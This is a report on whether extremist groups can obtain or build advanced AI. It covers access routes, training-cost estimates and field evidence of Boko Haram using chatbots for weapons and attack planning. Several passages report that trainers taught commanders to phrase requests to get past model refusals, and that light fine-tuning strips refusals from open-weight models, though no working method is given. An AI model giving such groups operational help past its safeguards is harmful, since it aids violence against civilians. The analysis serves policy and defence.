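# Can Extremist Groups Be Denied Advanced AI, and Can AI Defend Against Them?

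## What would it mean for an extremist group to acquire advanced AI?

Non-state extremist groups, such as Islamic State, al-Qaida and Boko Haram, are organisations outside any government that use or promote violence for ideological ends. Some already use artificial intelligence. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports accounts from former members that Boko Haram has used it for several years. Experts dispute how much further this could go and whether anyone could prevent it. People who think the danger is small often argue that having the best AI depends on money, chips and staff, and that extremist groups will always be short of all three.

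"Advanced" AI can mean a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or a model good enough for a particular harmful task. The standard for frontier models moves every few months, so a group that always ran a year behind would never have one, and the delay would put it at a disadvantage in a direct contest with a government's AI. But a model that is good enough to help with a particular task stays good enough after its makers release a better one, so a group that is behind could still use it for that task.

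### How companies make and run a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model is a large network of simple processing units whose connections vary in strength. Developers set those strengths by running enormous numbers of examples through the network and using an algorithm to adjust the connections when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes this process. The numbers that record these strengths are called the model weights, and the computation that produces them is called a training run.

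Pre-training is the stage that needs the most compute, meaning processing power (in practice, chips and the electricity to run them). Developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. It takes less compute but a great deal of human labour.

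Running a trained model to get answers, which is called inference, is cheap compared with training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute for inference because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. The quality of a model's answers therefore depends partly on the user's hardware, and someone with the weights of a strong model but only a weak computer may get little from them.

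Guardrails are the training and filters that developers add so that a model will refuse harmful requests. Post-training changes the model's weights, so every copy includes the protection it adds. The software that scans questions and answers runs on the company's servers, and the company's staff watch accounts, so a copy of the weights includes neither of these protections.

Matching an existing model also becomes cheaper over time. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Distillation trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it does not by itself advance the state of the art, but it spreads abilities to other models, even when the stronger model's weights are private. The capability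 lag is the time between a leading model gaining an ability and cheaper or open-weight models gaining it.

A group's gain from any of this is called uplift, meaning whatever a model adds to a person's ability beyond what that person could do with ordinary public sources. Qi Haotian, a contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, measures uplift against the actor's baseline skills. By that measure, a trained engineer may gain little from answers that help a novice a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that much of the information useful to attackers is already online. On that account, a model helps mainly by organising the material, fitting it to the user's case and suggesting what to try when something goes wrong.

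### Four routes to a model

The simplest route is an account with a company that runs a model on its own servers and lets customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The user needs an internet connection, an identity that the company will accept and a little money. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, puts the cost of access to models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad at several hundred dollars. The company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close the account, and governments can press it to do so. These controls are real but imperfect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the US Congress's audit office released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which common platforms produced viable attack plans.

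A group can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. It then needs suitable hardware and someone able to set the model up. The supply of models is not an obstacle, since Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026 by CSIS's count. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) put the number at "more than 200,000" in July 2025. These totals are a poor measure of how many powerful models are available. Even among the ten most downloaded in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and size is a rough guide to ability.

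A developer can prevent people from downloading a model's weights only by not publishing them. Özcan and colleagues explain that after release, people can copy and share the weights indefinitely, and that a user can weaken the model's built-in refusals with so little further training that well-meaning users sometimes do it by accident. Licence terms bind only those who respect them or whom a court can reach; Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban. One government cannot stop open-weight release by pressuring its own companies, since China has embraced the practice, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports.

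After a model is published, commercial data centres can still restrict some of its use by refusing customers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that running a model on one's own machine makes its use harder to monitor, but that people who run large models, or use a model heavily, are more likely to rely on commercial data centres. This control does not reach a group that runs a small model on its own laptop, and a small model may be all the group needs.

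The way to get a model whose weights its owner keeps private is to steal them. RAND focuses on protecting the weights because they embody everything expensive about a model: the compute, the data and the improvements in method. A thief who has them needs only enough compute for inference and a description of the model's architecture, which it might be possible to work out from the weights. The developer's security staff could stop a theft, with help from the state against the strongest attackers. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes a transfer easier to notice. Even so, RAND judged in 2024 that the weights of a leading model had already leaked beyond recovery once, and perhaps twice. An extremist group could benefit from such a leak without taking part in it.

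Lastly, a group could train its own model from scratch. That takes data, specialists and a very large number of chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Chip suppliers, data-centre owners and the governments that regulate them could all intervene, and Chan notes that the most powerful computing clusters are in just two countries, the United States and China. Secrecy about methods is a weaker barrier. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that techniques are harder to protect than weights, because people also carry them in their heads and can reveal them in conversation. A group that adapts a downloaded model has not trained one from scratch, since someone else paid for the original training run.

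Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, warns that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. His reasoning applies to a person running a model on ordinary equipment, but much less to a frontier training run, which needs a building full of chips and the power to run them.

### Which groups could take which route

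"Extremist group" covers actors with very different means. At one end are groups that hold territory and have premises, revenue and staff, such as Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s. It had skilled engineers, and Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* recounts how it developed an armed drone programme without a state sponsor. Such a capacity decays easily. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of the group's vehicle bombs fell, mainly because so many engineers had died and their practical knowledge was lost. Territory gives a group somewhere to put machines, but it also makes the group easier for its enemies to locate.

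A small cell is a handful of people who trust one another, with or without a link to a larger organisation. A lone attacker acts without their kind of support, though he may have absorbed a group's propaganda. CSIS judges that the most persistent threat in the United States often comes from individuals and small cells rather than disciplined hierarchies.

| Route | Group holding territory | Small cell | Lone attacker |
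|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a hosted model | Realistic | Realistic | Realistic |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Realistic; larger models if it can house or rent the hardware | Realistic with one technically able member | Realistic for small models |
| Stolen weights | Conceivable with skilled hackers or an insider | Unlikely without an insider or someone else's leak | Unlikely without inside access or someone else's leak |
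| Own frontier model | Very unlikely | No | No |

Theft is the hardest row to fill in. Both RAND studies sort attackers into five levels of capacity, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion. "Well-resourced terrorist organizations" are in the middle level, which is equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and existing attack tools. That level also includes famous criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them together because defending against them costs about the same, not because they are equally skilled. Its ratings describe the most capable member of each level, so they are better read as a ceiling for an extremist group than as an estimate of what Islamic State could do now.

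The other rows fit what scholars know about how such groups adopt technology. Broekaert and Clarke draw on Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment", according to which violent extremists tend to adopt tools that are cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and sold openly. A chatbot account meets nearly all of these conditions, while a frontier training run meets none. CSIS likewise expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open models. These are generalisations from past technologies, and a rich group with unusual patrons could be an exception, but no one has yet identified a group that has tried to build a frontier model.

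Islamic State can also acquire AI without its central leadership obtaining anything, because it now works through regional branches, semi-official media outlets, online supporters and attackers who act in its name without orders. Broekaert and Clarke trace its use of generative AI to supporters who experimented with propaganda images in or around 2023, well before any branch issued guidance. Measures that assume a company can identify and refuse a single buyer are poorly suited to such an organisation.

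### The three claims

The argument that all this is manageable rests on three claims: that extremist groups cannot afford advanced AI, that governments and companies can deny them access, and that better-resourced defenders will use their own AI to contain whatever the groups obtain anyway. Denial here means any measure to stop a group from obtaining or using a technology, such as closing an account, withholding model weights or restricting chip sales. Counter-AI is AI that defenders use to detect, block or undo what a hostile actor does with AI.

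The cost of training a frontier model is an obstacle only for a group that wants to train its own. A customer pays for inference, and a group that downloads or steals a model pays for hardware. Even if no extremist group can ever afford a frontier training run, the other three routes of buying access, downloading and theft remain open. Training costs would matter more if training were the only way to get a capable model that nobody supervises, but a downloaded model already offers that, although its capabilities lag somewhat behind the frontier.

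Much therefore depends on denial, which is only as effective as its weakest point. If one company bans a user, another may not. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage", in which hostile users seek out the least restrictive system in either the United States or China. Similarly, one developer may withhold a model it thinks too dangerous to release while another gives away a model that is nearly as capable. How well denial works also depends on the actor. Suppliers can withhold the hardware a territorial group needs to run large models, but no checkpoint remains to stop a lone attacker who has already downloaded a small one.

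When denial fails, protection depends on the defenders. Sam Altman and Elon Musk offered an early version of the hopeful view in a 2015 interview about the founding of OpenAI. CSIS takes a related position, predicting that AI will strengthen counterterrorism as well as terrorism, often while eroding privacy and civil liberties. But defenders with superior resources may still respond too late. Broekaert and Clarke describe a pattern in which extremists first use a new technology clumsily, then improve, then become sharply more effective, and then contend with defenders who try to curb them. Partial denial can help, since a delay of even some months gives defenders time to work with the stronger models first. The delay helps most against harms that software can intercept, such as fraudulent messages or network intrusions, and less against guns and bombs, which by CSIS's figures accounted for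 over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

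## How are extremist groups using AI now?

Extremist groups use AI to make propaganda, and former members of one group say it also helped them build bombs and plan attacks. Propaganda is easy to study because groups publish it, but they plan attacks in private, so researchers learn about planning mostly from defectors and court files. Broekaert and Clarke trace warnings about such misuse to at least 2018. Few researchers had asked the people involved before July 2026, when Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a field study of Boko Haram.

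### Inside Boko Haram

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that people rarely agree to talk about the subject, and that almost a decade of work on the group made the interviews possible.

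According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said they had used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives repeatedly visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach commanders to use such tools. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. The trainers, some of whom had links to Islamic State, supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught the commanders how to phrase requests and get past refusals, and gave further help afterwards. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that the laptops came with encryption software.

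Former JAS members said they too had received training, through different jihadist contacts. Juelich concludes that knowledge of AI is spreading through the same channels that armed groups have long used to share weapons skills, battlefield tactics and experience with drones.

Both factions set up specialist units that worked behind the front line. Members of these units asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions up to a commander or unit member, who consulted a chatbot and sent back the answer.

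CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions staffed these units with trusted people from senior operational and technical posts, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Such people should gain less from AI than novices by Qi Haotian's measure of uplift. But they are also better able to spot errors before someone is killed, and they have the materials and experience to act on correct answers. One former fighter told Juelich that trial and error could be fatal and that AI provided accuracy.

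The interviewees described uses of AI at every stage of an operation. Before attacks, members asked chatbots to help them identify captured military equipment, fix weapons that did not work and improve explosive devices. During operations they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said AI helped the group learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Some interviewees said they were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but they described only conventional uses of AI.

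HSToday's account suggests that these arrangements will outlast any single member, because the devices, payments and rules of access remain when someone dies or leaves. That would make them more durable than Islamic State's bomb-making in Mosul, which deteriorated as its engineers were killed. But the units are vulnerable because they rely on contacts abroad to help with accounts and on companies not noticing who their customers are.

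### How much the interviews can establish

Former members of rival factions gave Juelich similar accounts, and the factions had learned from different trainers, so the interviewees were probably not all repeating one invented story. Their accounts still depend on what they remembered and chose to tell. Because the factions restricted access to the tools so tightly, some interviewees may have known of them only from their commanders.

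They were also poorly placed to judge how much difference AI had made. A commander who loses 60 men in one attack may decide to send fewer next time without a chatbot's advice. Several interviewees said that the group's explosives had become more powerful, but the networks that supplied the AI trainers also pass on weapons skills, so some of the improvement could have come from people. Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. To measure the effect, a researcher would need records of how often bombs failed, or how many fighters died per attack, before and after the training, and the same records for fighters whose commanders had received no training.

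Accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, which fits better with testimony about training sessions that continued into 2025. Either way, the interviewees mostly described models that companies have since replaced.

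Juelich did not test whether the group's methods of getting past refusals would work against the latest safeguards. Companies may have closed some of the gaps that the trainers taught people to exploit. But newer models are also more capable once someone gets past their safeguards, so Boko Haram could get either less or more from a chatbot today than Juelich found.

### Plots and attacks elsewhere

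Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a list of publicly known cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) lists more than 30. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

Those deaths don't measure the harm AI caused, because an attacker who asked a chatbot about a target might have killed the same people without asking. The list covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so some of the attackers may have had no connection to an extremist group or ideology. But the total leaves out every plot in which the use of AI never became public. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, adds in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier.

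A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 illustrates how hard it is to judge how much AI helps extremists prepare attacks. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet against the main accused, who had links to al-Qaida in the Indian Subcontinent. According to CSIS, the charge sheet reportedly alleges that he used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an improvised rocket. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't establish whether he learned more from the chatbot or from the videos.

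Lone attackers use chatbots somewhat differently from groups. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network, reports in GNET (2026) that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and work on weapons. Individuals have used chatbots to write manifestos and elaborate fantasies of attacks, as well as to get practical help. Someone acting alone may have nobody else to ask for that help, unlike a member of Boko Haram who knows a bomb-maker.

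Hadley worries most about people who radicalise themselves. He thinks a model that refuses to give instructions can still do harm over a long conversation by settling a user's doubts or taking a plan seriously. CSIS also expects chatbots to act as mentors or companions to some potential attackers, but cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists. A record of such a conversation cannot by itself show whether the user would have turned violent without the chatbot.

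### Propaganda and the two jihadist movements

Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, Islamic State Khorasan Province, has reportedly run AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023. The branch produced fake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, according to CSIS. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May, a synthetic newsreader presented the news. A synthetic newsreader is useful to the group because the police cannot identify or arrest it.

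AI also makes translation much cheaper. To reach people in many countries, a movement once needed translators for each language, but now a few people with a chatbot can do much of that work. BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes research by Meili Criezis, which found that Islamic State supporters have used AI-generated images to get the group's material past the filters on Instagram and Facebook.

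CSIS cites a report that at least one al-Qaida affiliate offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, along with a guide to using chatbots to radicalise potential recruits. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, argues that the two movements think differently about the technology.

Attitudes can also vary within a movement. In April 2025 the Qiman Electronic Foundation, a prominent Islamic State media outlet, issued a guide in English and Arabic that warned supporters about the dangers of AI tools, especially to their privacy. By then the Khorasan branch had reportedly been training its propagandists to use AI for about two years. A group can value a chatbot and still worry that the company running it will see every question. This worry may explain why Boko Haram's factions let so few people use their accounts.

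GNET found that the fake newsreaders did not become an established method and that groups still rely mainly on conventional tools for audio, video and images. Making more propaganda does not guarantee more recruits. CSIS points out that most propaganda fails, that many people who see it reject it, and that social media companies have far more expertise in finding it than extremist groups have in hiding it.

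In a September 2026 report, CTED, the secretariat of the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, described AI as one of several trends in terrorist propaganda. The others include recruitment through video games, graphic footage of killings, and online subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake. According to Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026), CTED found that propaganda now helps groups recruit, raise money and govern territory, and that these groups change their methods faster than governments change laws and policies.

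CTED also describes an earlier shift that makes AI's contribution look smaller. Al-Qaida once sent out centrally produced messages, mainly on physical media. In the mid-2010s, years before today's chatbots existed, Islamic State began distributing large amounts of material online in many languages. Social media had already made this output possible, but AI makes it easier to sustain and gives smaller groups a chance to imitate it.

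### Efficiency or transformation?

Most specialists who have written about these cases think that AI makes existing terrorist activities more efficient without creating new kinds of terrorism. CSIS predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", partly because groups tend to keep using methods they know will work. A new weapon that fails can waste scarce money, expose members to the police and embarrass the group. AI also does not help with many of the hardest parts of an attack. Inexperienced attackers panic or make mistakes, and a large operation needs money, logistics and people who trust one another.

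Hadley took a similar view in July 2025, when he said terrorists were using AI to "accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (quoted in ADF, 2026). A year later, writing in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, he agreed with nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning, including their point that terrorists prefer cheap, simple tools. But he thinks this preference is a reason to worry more about AI, because a capable model running privately on a group's own hardware could satisfy it.

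In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says that terrorist groups have adopted AI "much faster, more extensively and more systematically" than researchers had thought. She is describing how far AI has entered groups' routine work, while the sceptics are mainly concerned with how much it changes what a group can do. Both could be right, since AI could change how a group works day to day without greatly changing what it is able to do.

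The efficiency view better explains what people have done with AI. Boko Haram's members asked chatbots for help with bombs, guns and raids, which they had already used for years. The accused man in Delhi allegedly learned from YouTube as well as ChatGPT. GNET examined publicly available cases of AI-assisted planning and found none in which AI appeared to have provided a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. It also doubted whether at least two of the three cases it discussed were terrorism.

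But that view explains less well why two rival factions would each create a specialist unit, assign experienced people to it and pay for subscriptions. The most likely explanation is that commanders found the advice useful, even if they could not measure how useful. They might instead have acted out of enthusiasm, as companies sometimes do with new technology, and HSToday's account describes strong enthusiasm for AI inside the group. But an armed group with few engineers is less likely to take some of them away from other work for that reason alone.

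Juelich's findings also weaken the argument that operational use must be rare because analysts had found few cases of it. That inference was reasonable, but a unit in a remote camp can consult a chatbot about a faulty weapon without leaving any trace on social media, and such use seldom leads to a trial. Analysts who relied on public cases would probably have missed Boko Haram's units even if they had been operating for years.

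The evidence so far therefore supports the sceptics' view of what AI can do for a single attack, and Juelich's view of how thoroughly a group can adopt it. But greater efficiency can still lead to more deaths. CSIS notes that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out large numbers of attacks, and Boko Haram is such a group. Clearer evidence that AI had transformed a group's abilities would be a type of attack the group had previously lacked the skill to attempt, with chat records showing what the model contributed.

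### Which routes the groups used

Boko Haram used the simplest of the four routes, an account with a hosted model. The interviewees described accounts and subscriptions, although the group could also have tried to run some DeepSeek and Meta models itself, because both companies publish the weights of some of their models. The man accused of the Delhi bombing allegedly used ChatGPT, also a hosted service.

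It is less clear whether extremists used hosted or downloaded models for propaganda and in the cases on Tech Against Terrorism's list. ADF describes the tools behind the fake newsreaders as cheap and user-friendly, which could be true of either. The figure of at least 11 tools does not separate the two.

Police can demand a company's records, so investigators are also more likely to discover the use of hosted models than downloaded ones. Court cases will therefore tend to understate how often people download models. Juelich's evidence is less prone to this bias, because her interviewees could have described a downloaded model as easily as a hosted one.

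Boko Haram's factions got access to AI with laptops, subscriptions and outside contacts who knew how to set up the accounts, so they had no need to steal or train a model. There is no public evidence that any extremist group has stolen a model's weights.

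## Could an extremist group afford to build its own advanced AI?

In December 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that terrorists lacked the means to do great harm with open-source AI. As Business Insider reported, he told *Wired* that they would need "access to 2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", as well as money and talented staff. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips most developers use to train and run AI models. LeCun thought even China lacked the means, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. Meta was then a leading advocate of open release, so he was also defending his employer's policy.

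The argument does not fully answer worries about open-source models, because a group can download one instead of training its own. But LeCun's list fairly describes what a group would need to train a model from scratch, and there is now enough evidence on costs to test it.

### What companies spend on a frontier model

Developers seldom publish their costs, so outsiders have to estimate them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, did this for models that were among the ten largest training runs when they came out. Chips keep some of their value after a run, so the researchers charged each run only for the value its chips lost while it lasted, a method called amortisation. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. In simplified form:

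amortised cost = value of the hardware at the start × fraction of a year in use × 0.32

Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, counting amortised hardware and electricity. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. Estimates based on chip rental prices were about twice as high as amortised ones on average, which would explain why RAND cited $78 million for the same model.

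A company can spread the price of its chips over several years of training models and serving paying customers. An extremist group that could not rent chips would have to pay the full price upfront, and it might lose the chips in a raid a month later. For such a group, the $800 million is the more relevant figure.

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the most expensive run would pass $1 billion by 2027. *Trends in AI* (2026), from Epoch AI, where most of Cottier's team worked, now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a current frontier run uses about $500 million of compute and that the next generation will need between $1 billion and $10 billion. Their estimate for current runs is close to the best-documented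 recent case, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025 and which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train.

These growth rates do not fit every estimate. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run in Epoch's database as of July 2026 cost about $400 million, only about ten times as much as GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought the cost to about $740 million by then, and growth of 3.5 times to about $2.6 billion. Costs may have risen more slowly than the trend, or companies may no longer disclose enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs. The second explanation seems more likely because their budgets have grown so fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, although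 that money also pays for serving customers.

All these figures for single models cover only the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Before it, developers run experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took only 9.6 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12.3 and 22.6 per cent, based on spending they had to disclose when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs for Moshi, a speech model from a smaller laboratory, took between 1 and 16 per cent of the compute for each component and stage of training.

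Cottier and colleagues had assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, but the newer figures imply between 4 and 10 times. The newer figures probably overstate what any one model needs, because they cover a whole company's research. They are also partly estimates. The research totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the companies' listing documents, but OpenAI's comes from press reports that Epoch AI compiled, and Epoch's researchers estimated the cost of the final runs at all three companies.

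Staff are the other large expense. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, while electricity accounted for only 2 to 6 per cent. Even the small developers spend heavily on staff. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax spent $48 million on them in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $72 million in six months. None of this includes the cost of building a data centre. A typical one-gigawatt site, close in size to the largest in operation, costs $38 billion up front.

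An extremist group that tried to build its own frontier model would be attempting something most governments cannot do. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that states with little existing capability cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such systems.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

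The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to contradict this in December 2024, when it released a model called V3 and reported that training it had cost about $5.6 million. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek was close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. If that was the price of a leading model, a moderately rich extremist group could afford one.

The figure is the number of GPU-hours used in training multiplied by the price of each. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and Introl's *DeepSeek V4*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, gives a total of 2.788 million at about $2 each. *J · Cost Stack*, an online guide to AI costs, puts the cluster at 2,048 H800s, which are H100 chips that Nvidia modified to comply with American export rules. A year after LeCun said that even China lacked the means, a Chinese company had trained a strong model on almost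 exactly the number of chips he named.

DeepSeek presented $5.6 million as only part of the cost of V3. Its technical report says that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments, and that the $2 is an assumed rental price, so the sum leaves out the cost of buying the cluster. It also leaves out salaries and data. DeepSeek's work on other models helped keep the sum low. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning V3 reportedly cost only about $10,000 because DeepSeek distilled from another of its models, R1, which it also had to develop.

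If V3's final run took the same share of compute as the final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, renting compute for the whole project would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. A latecomer might pay less, since it can copy what has worked for others. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak signs of it. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its compute to final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai, which was also catching up, hardly differed from OpenAI.

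*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) presents these costs as much more manageable, describing the leading open reasoning models as "built at costs accessible to a wide range of state and non-state actors". That is defensible if it refers to companies and counts only the final training runs, but it is misleading about armed groups. MiniMax, one of the lower-spending developers, had total expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025.

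### Repeating the run

To repeat V3's final run on its own machines, a group would have to pay for hardware and power. *J · Cost Stack* prices an H100, which can stand in for the H800, at $25,000 to $31,000. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.23 to cover the network connecting the servers. Epoch AI's method for Grok 4 estimates average power draw by starting with 700 watts per chip, doubling it for other equipment, adding a fifth for cooling and electrical losses, and taking three-quarters of the result.

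| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chips | 2,048 × $25,000–31,000 | $51–63 million |
| Complete cluster | Bare chips × 1.64 × 1.23 | $103–128 million |
| Length of the run | 2.788 million GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 chips | 57 days |
| Peak power | 2,048 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.2 | 3.5 megawatts |
| Average power | Three-quarters of peak | 2.6 megawatts |
| Electricity | 3.6 gigawatt-hours at 8–20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.3–0.7 million |
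| Staff for one year | 50 specialists × $330,000 | $16.5 million |

The number of specialists is a guess. GPT-3 had 25 named contributors and GPT-4 had 284, many of whom probably worked on it only part of the time. The $330,000 is the median that Cottier and colleagues used for a year's pay and overheads at a leading company. An extremist group that could find such specialists might pay them far less.

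The cluster costs about twenty times DeepSeek's figure, but the two are consistent. By the amortisation formula, a cluster worth $103 million to $128 million loses $5 million to $6.5 million of its value in 57 days. So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what the run used up, though someone starting with nothing would have to pay far more.

A group with its own cluster could run its experiments on the same machines, so the experiments would mainly add time. If experiments and the final run divided computing time in the proportions Denain and Wu found, the 57-day final run would come at the end of 8 to 19 months of computing. The cluster would need power, cooling and spare parts throughout.

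The group would end up with a model roughly as good as V3, whose weights DeepSeek has let anyone download since December 2024, so it is hard to see why a group would build its own. A group that wanted a model without refusals, or one that reflected its own ideology, could adapt a downloaded model for a tiny fraction of the price. The cost of reaching V3's level keeps falling as methods improve, but better methods also improve the free models.

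### What Islamic State could pay

Islamic State was at its richest in 2014 and 2015, when it governed several million people in Iraq and Syria. *Caliphate in Decline* (Heißner, Neumann and colleagues, 2017), a study by King's College London and the accountancy firm EY, estimated the group's income at $970 million to $1.89 billion in 2014 and $520 million to $870 million in 2016. More than half of the 2014 income came from seizures, confiscations and fines, including cash from captured banks, and the group could not repeat those seizures without conquering new cities.

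A group with that income today could buy the 2,048-chip cluster for 5 to 13 per cent of one year's revenue. Islamic State also had to pay fighters and run towns, so this would have been a heavy commitment, but the group spent large sums on other military projects. LeCun's requirement of "enough money" would not have stopped the group from attempting a model like V3.

Cost would have stopped Islamic State from building a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for Grok 4 cost $490 million, between a quarter and a half of Islamic State's income in its best year. That figure covers only the rental or amortised cost of the hardware for that run, not the price of buying it. Colossus, the computer on which xAI trained Grok 4, contained over $7 billion of hardware by June 2025, according to Epoch AI, almost four times the highest estimate of Islamic State's income in 2014.

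Its central leadership is now far poorer. UN monitoring reports put its reserves at roughly $10 million to $25 million by early 2024, down from estimates in the hundreds of millions a few years before. These reserves are not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which are annual income, and the regional branches raise money of their own. Even so, the leadership could not have bought the cluster. It could have rented chips for a single final run for $5.6 million, about a fifth to just over half of its reserves, but that sum would not have covered the experiments needed to learn how to do the run properly.

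Al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's affiliate in Somalia, is probably in a better position. UN experts and the US Treasury have estimated its income at around $100 million a year, mostly from taxing trade and extorting businesses. The cluster would cost at least a year's income.

### Money, chips, staff or secrecy

A group with enough money might still be unable to buy the chips. When LeCun spoke, 2,000 advanced GPUs were a large order. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, more than 700 times the size of DeepSeek's cluster. An order for 2,000 chips therefore no longer attracts attention by its size, so a supplier would have to notice something odd about the buyer. A front company in a peaceful country would have a much better chance of getting the chips than a purchasing agent for a group at war, and export controls would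 make the purchase harder in some countries.

If the group rented the chips, it would not have to receive and install 256 servers, assuming eight chips in each. But the rental company would know, or believe it knew, who was paying, and it could stop the run at any point in its two months. Few customers rent 2,000 chips at once, so the company would have good reason to find out who this customer is.

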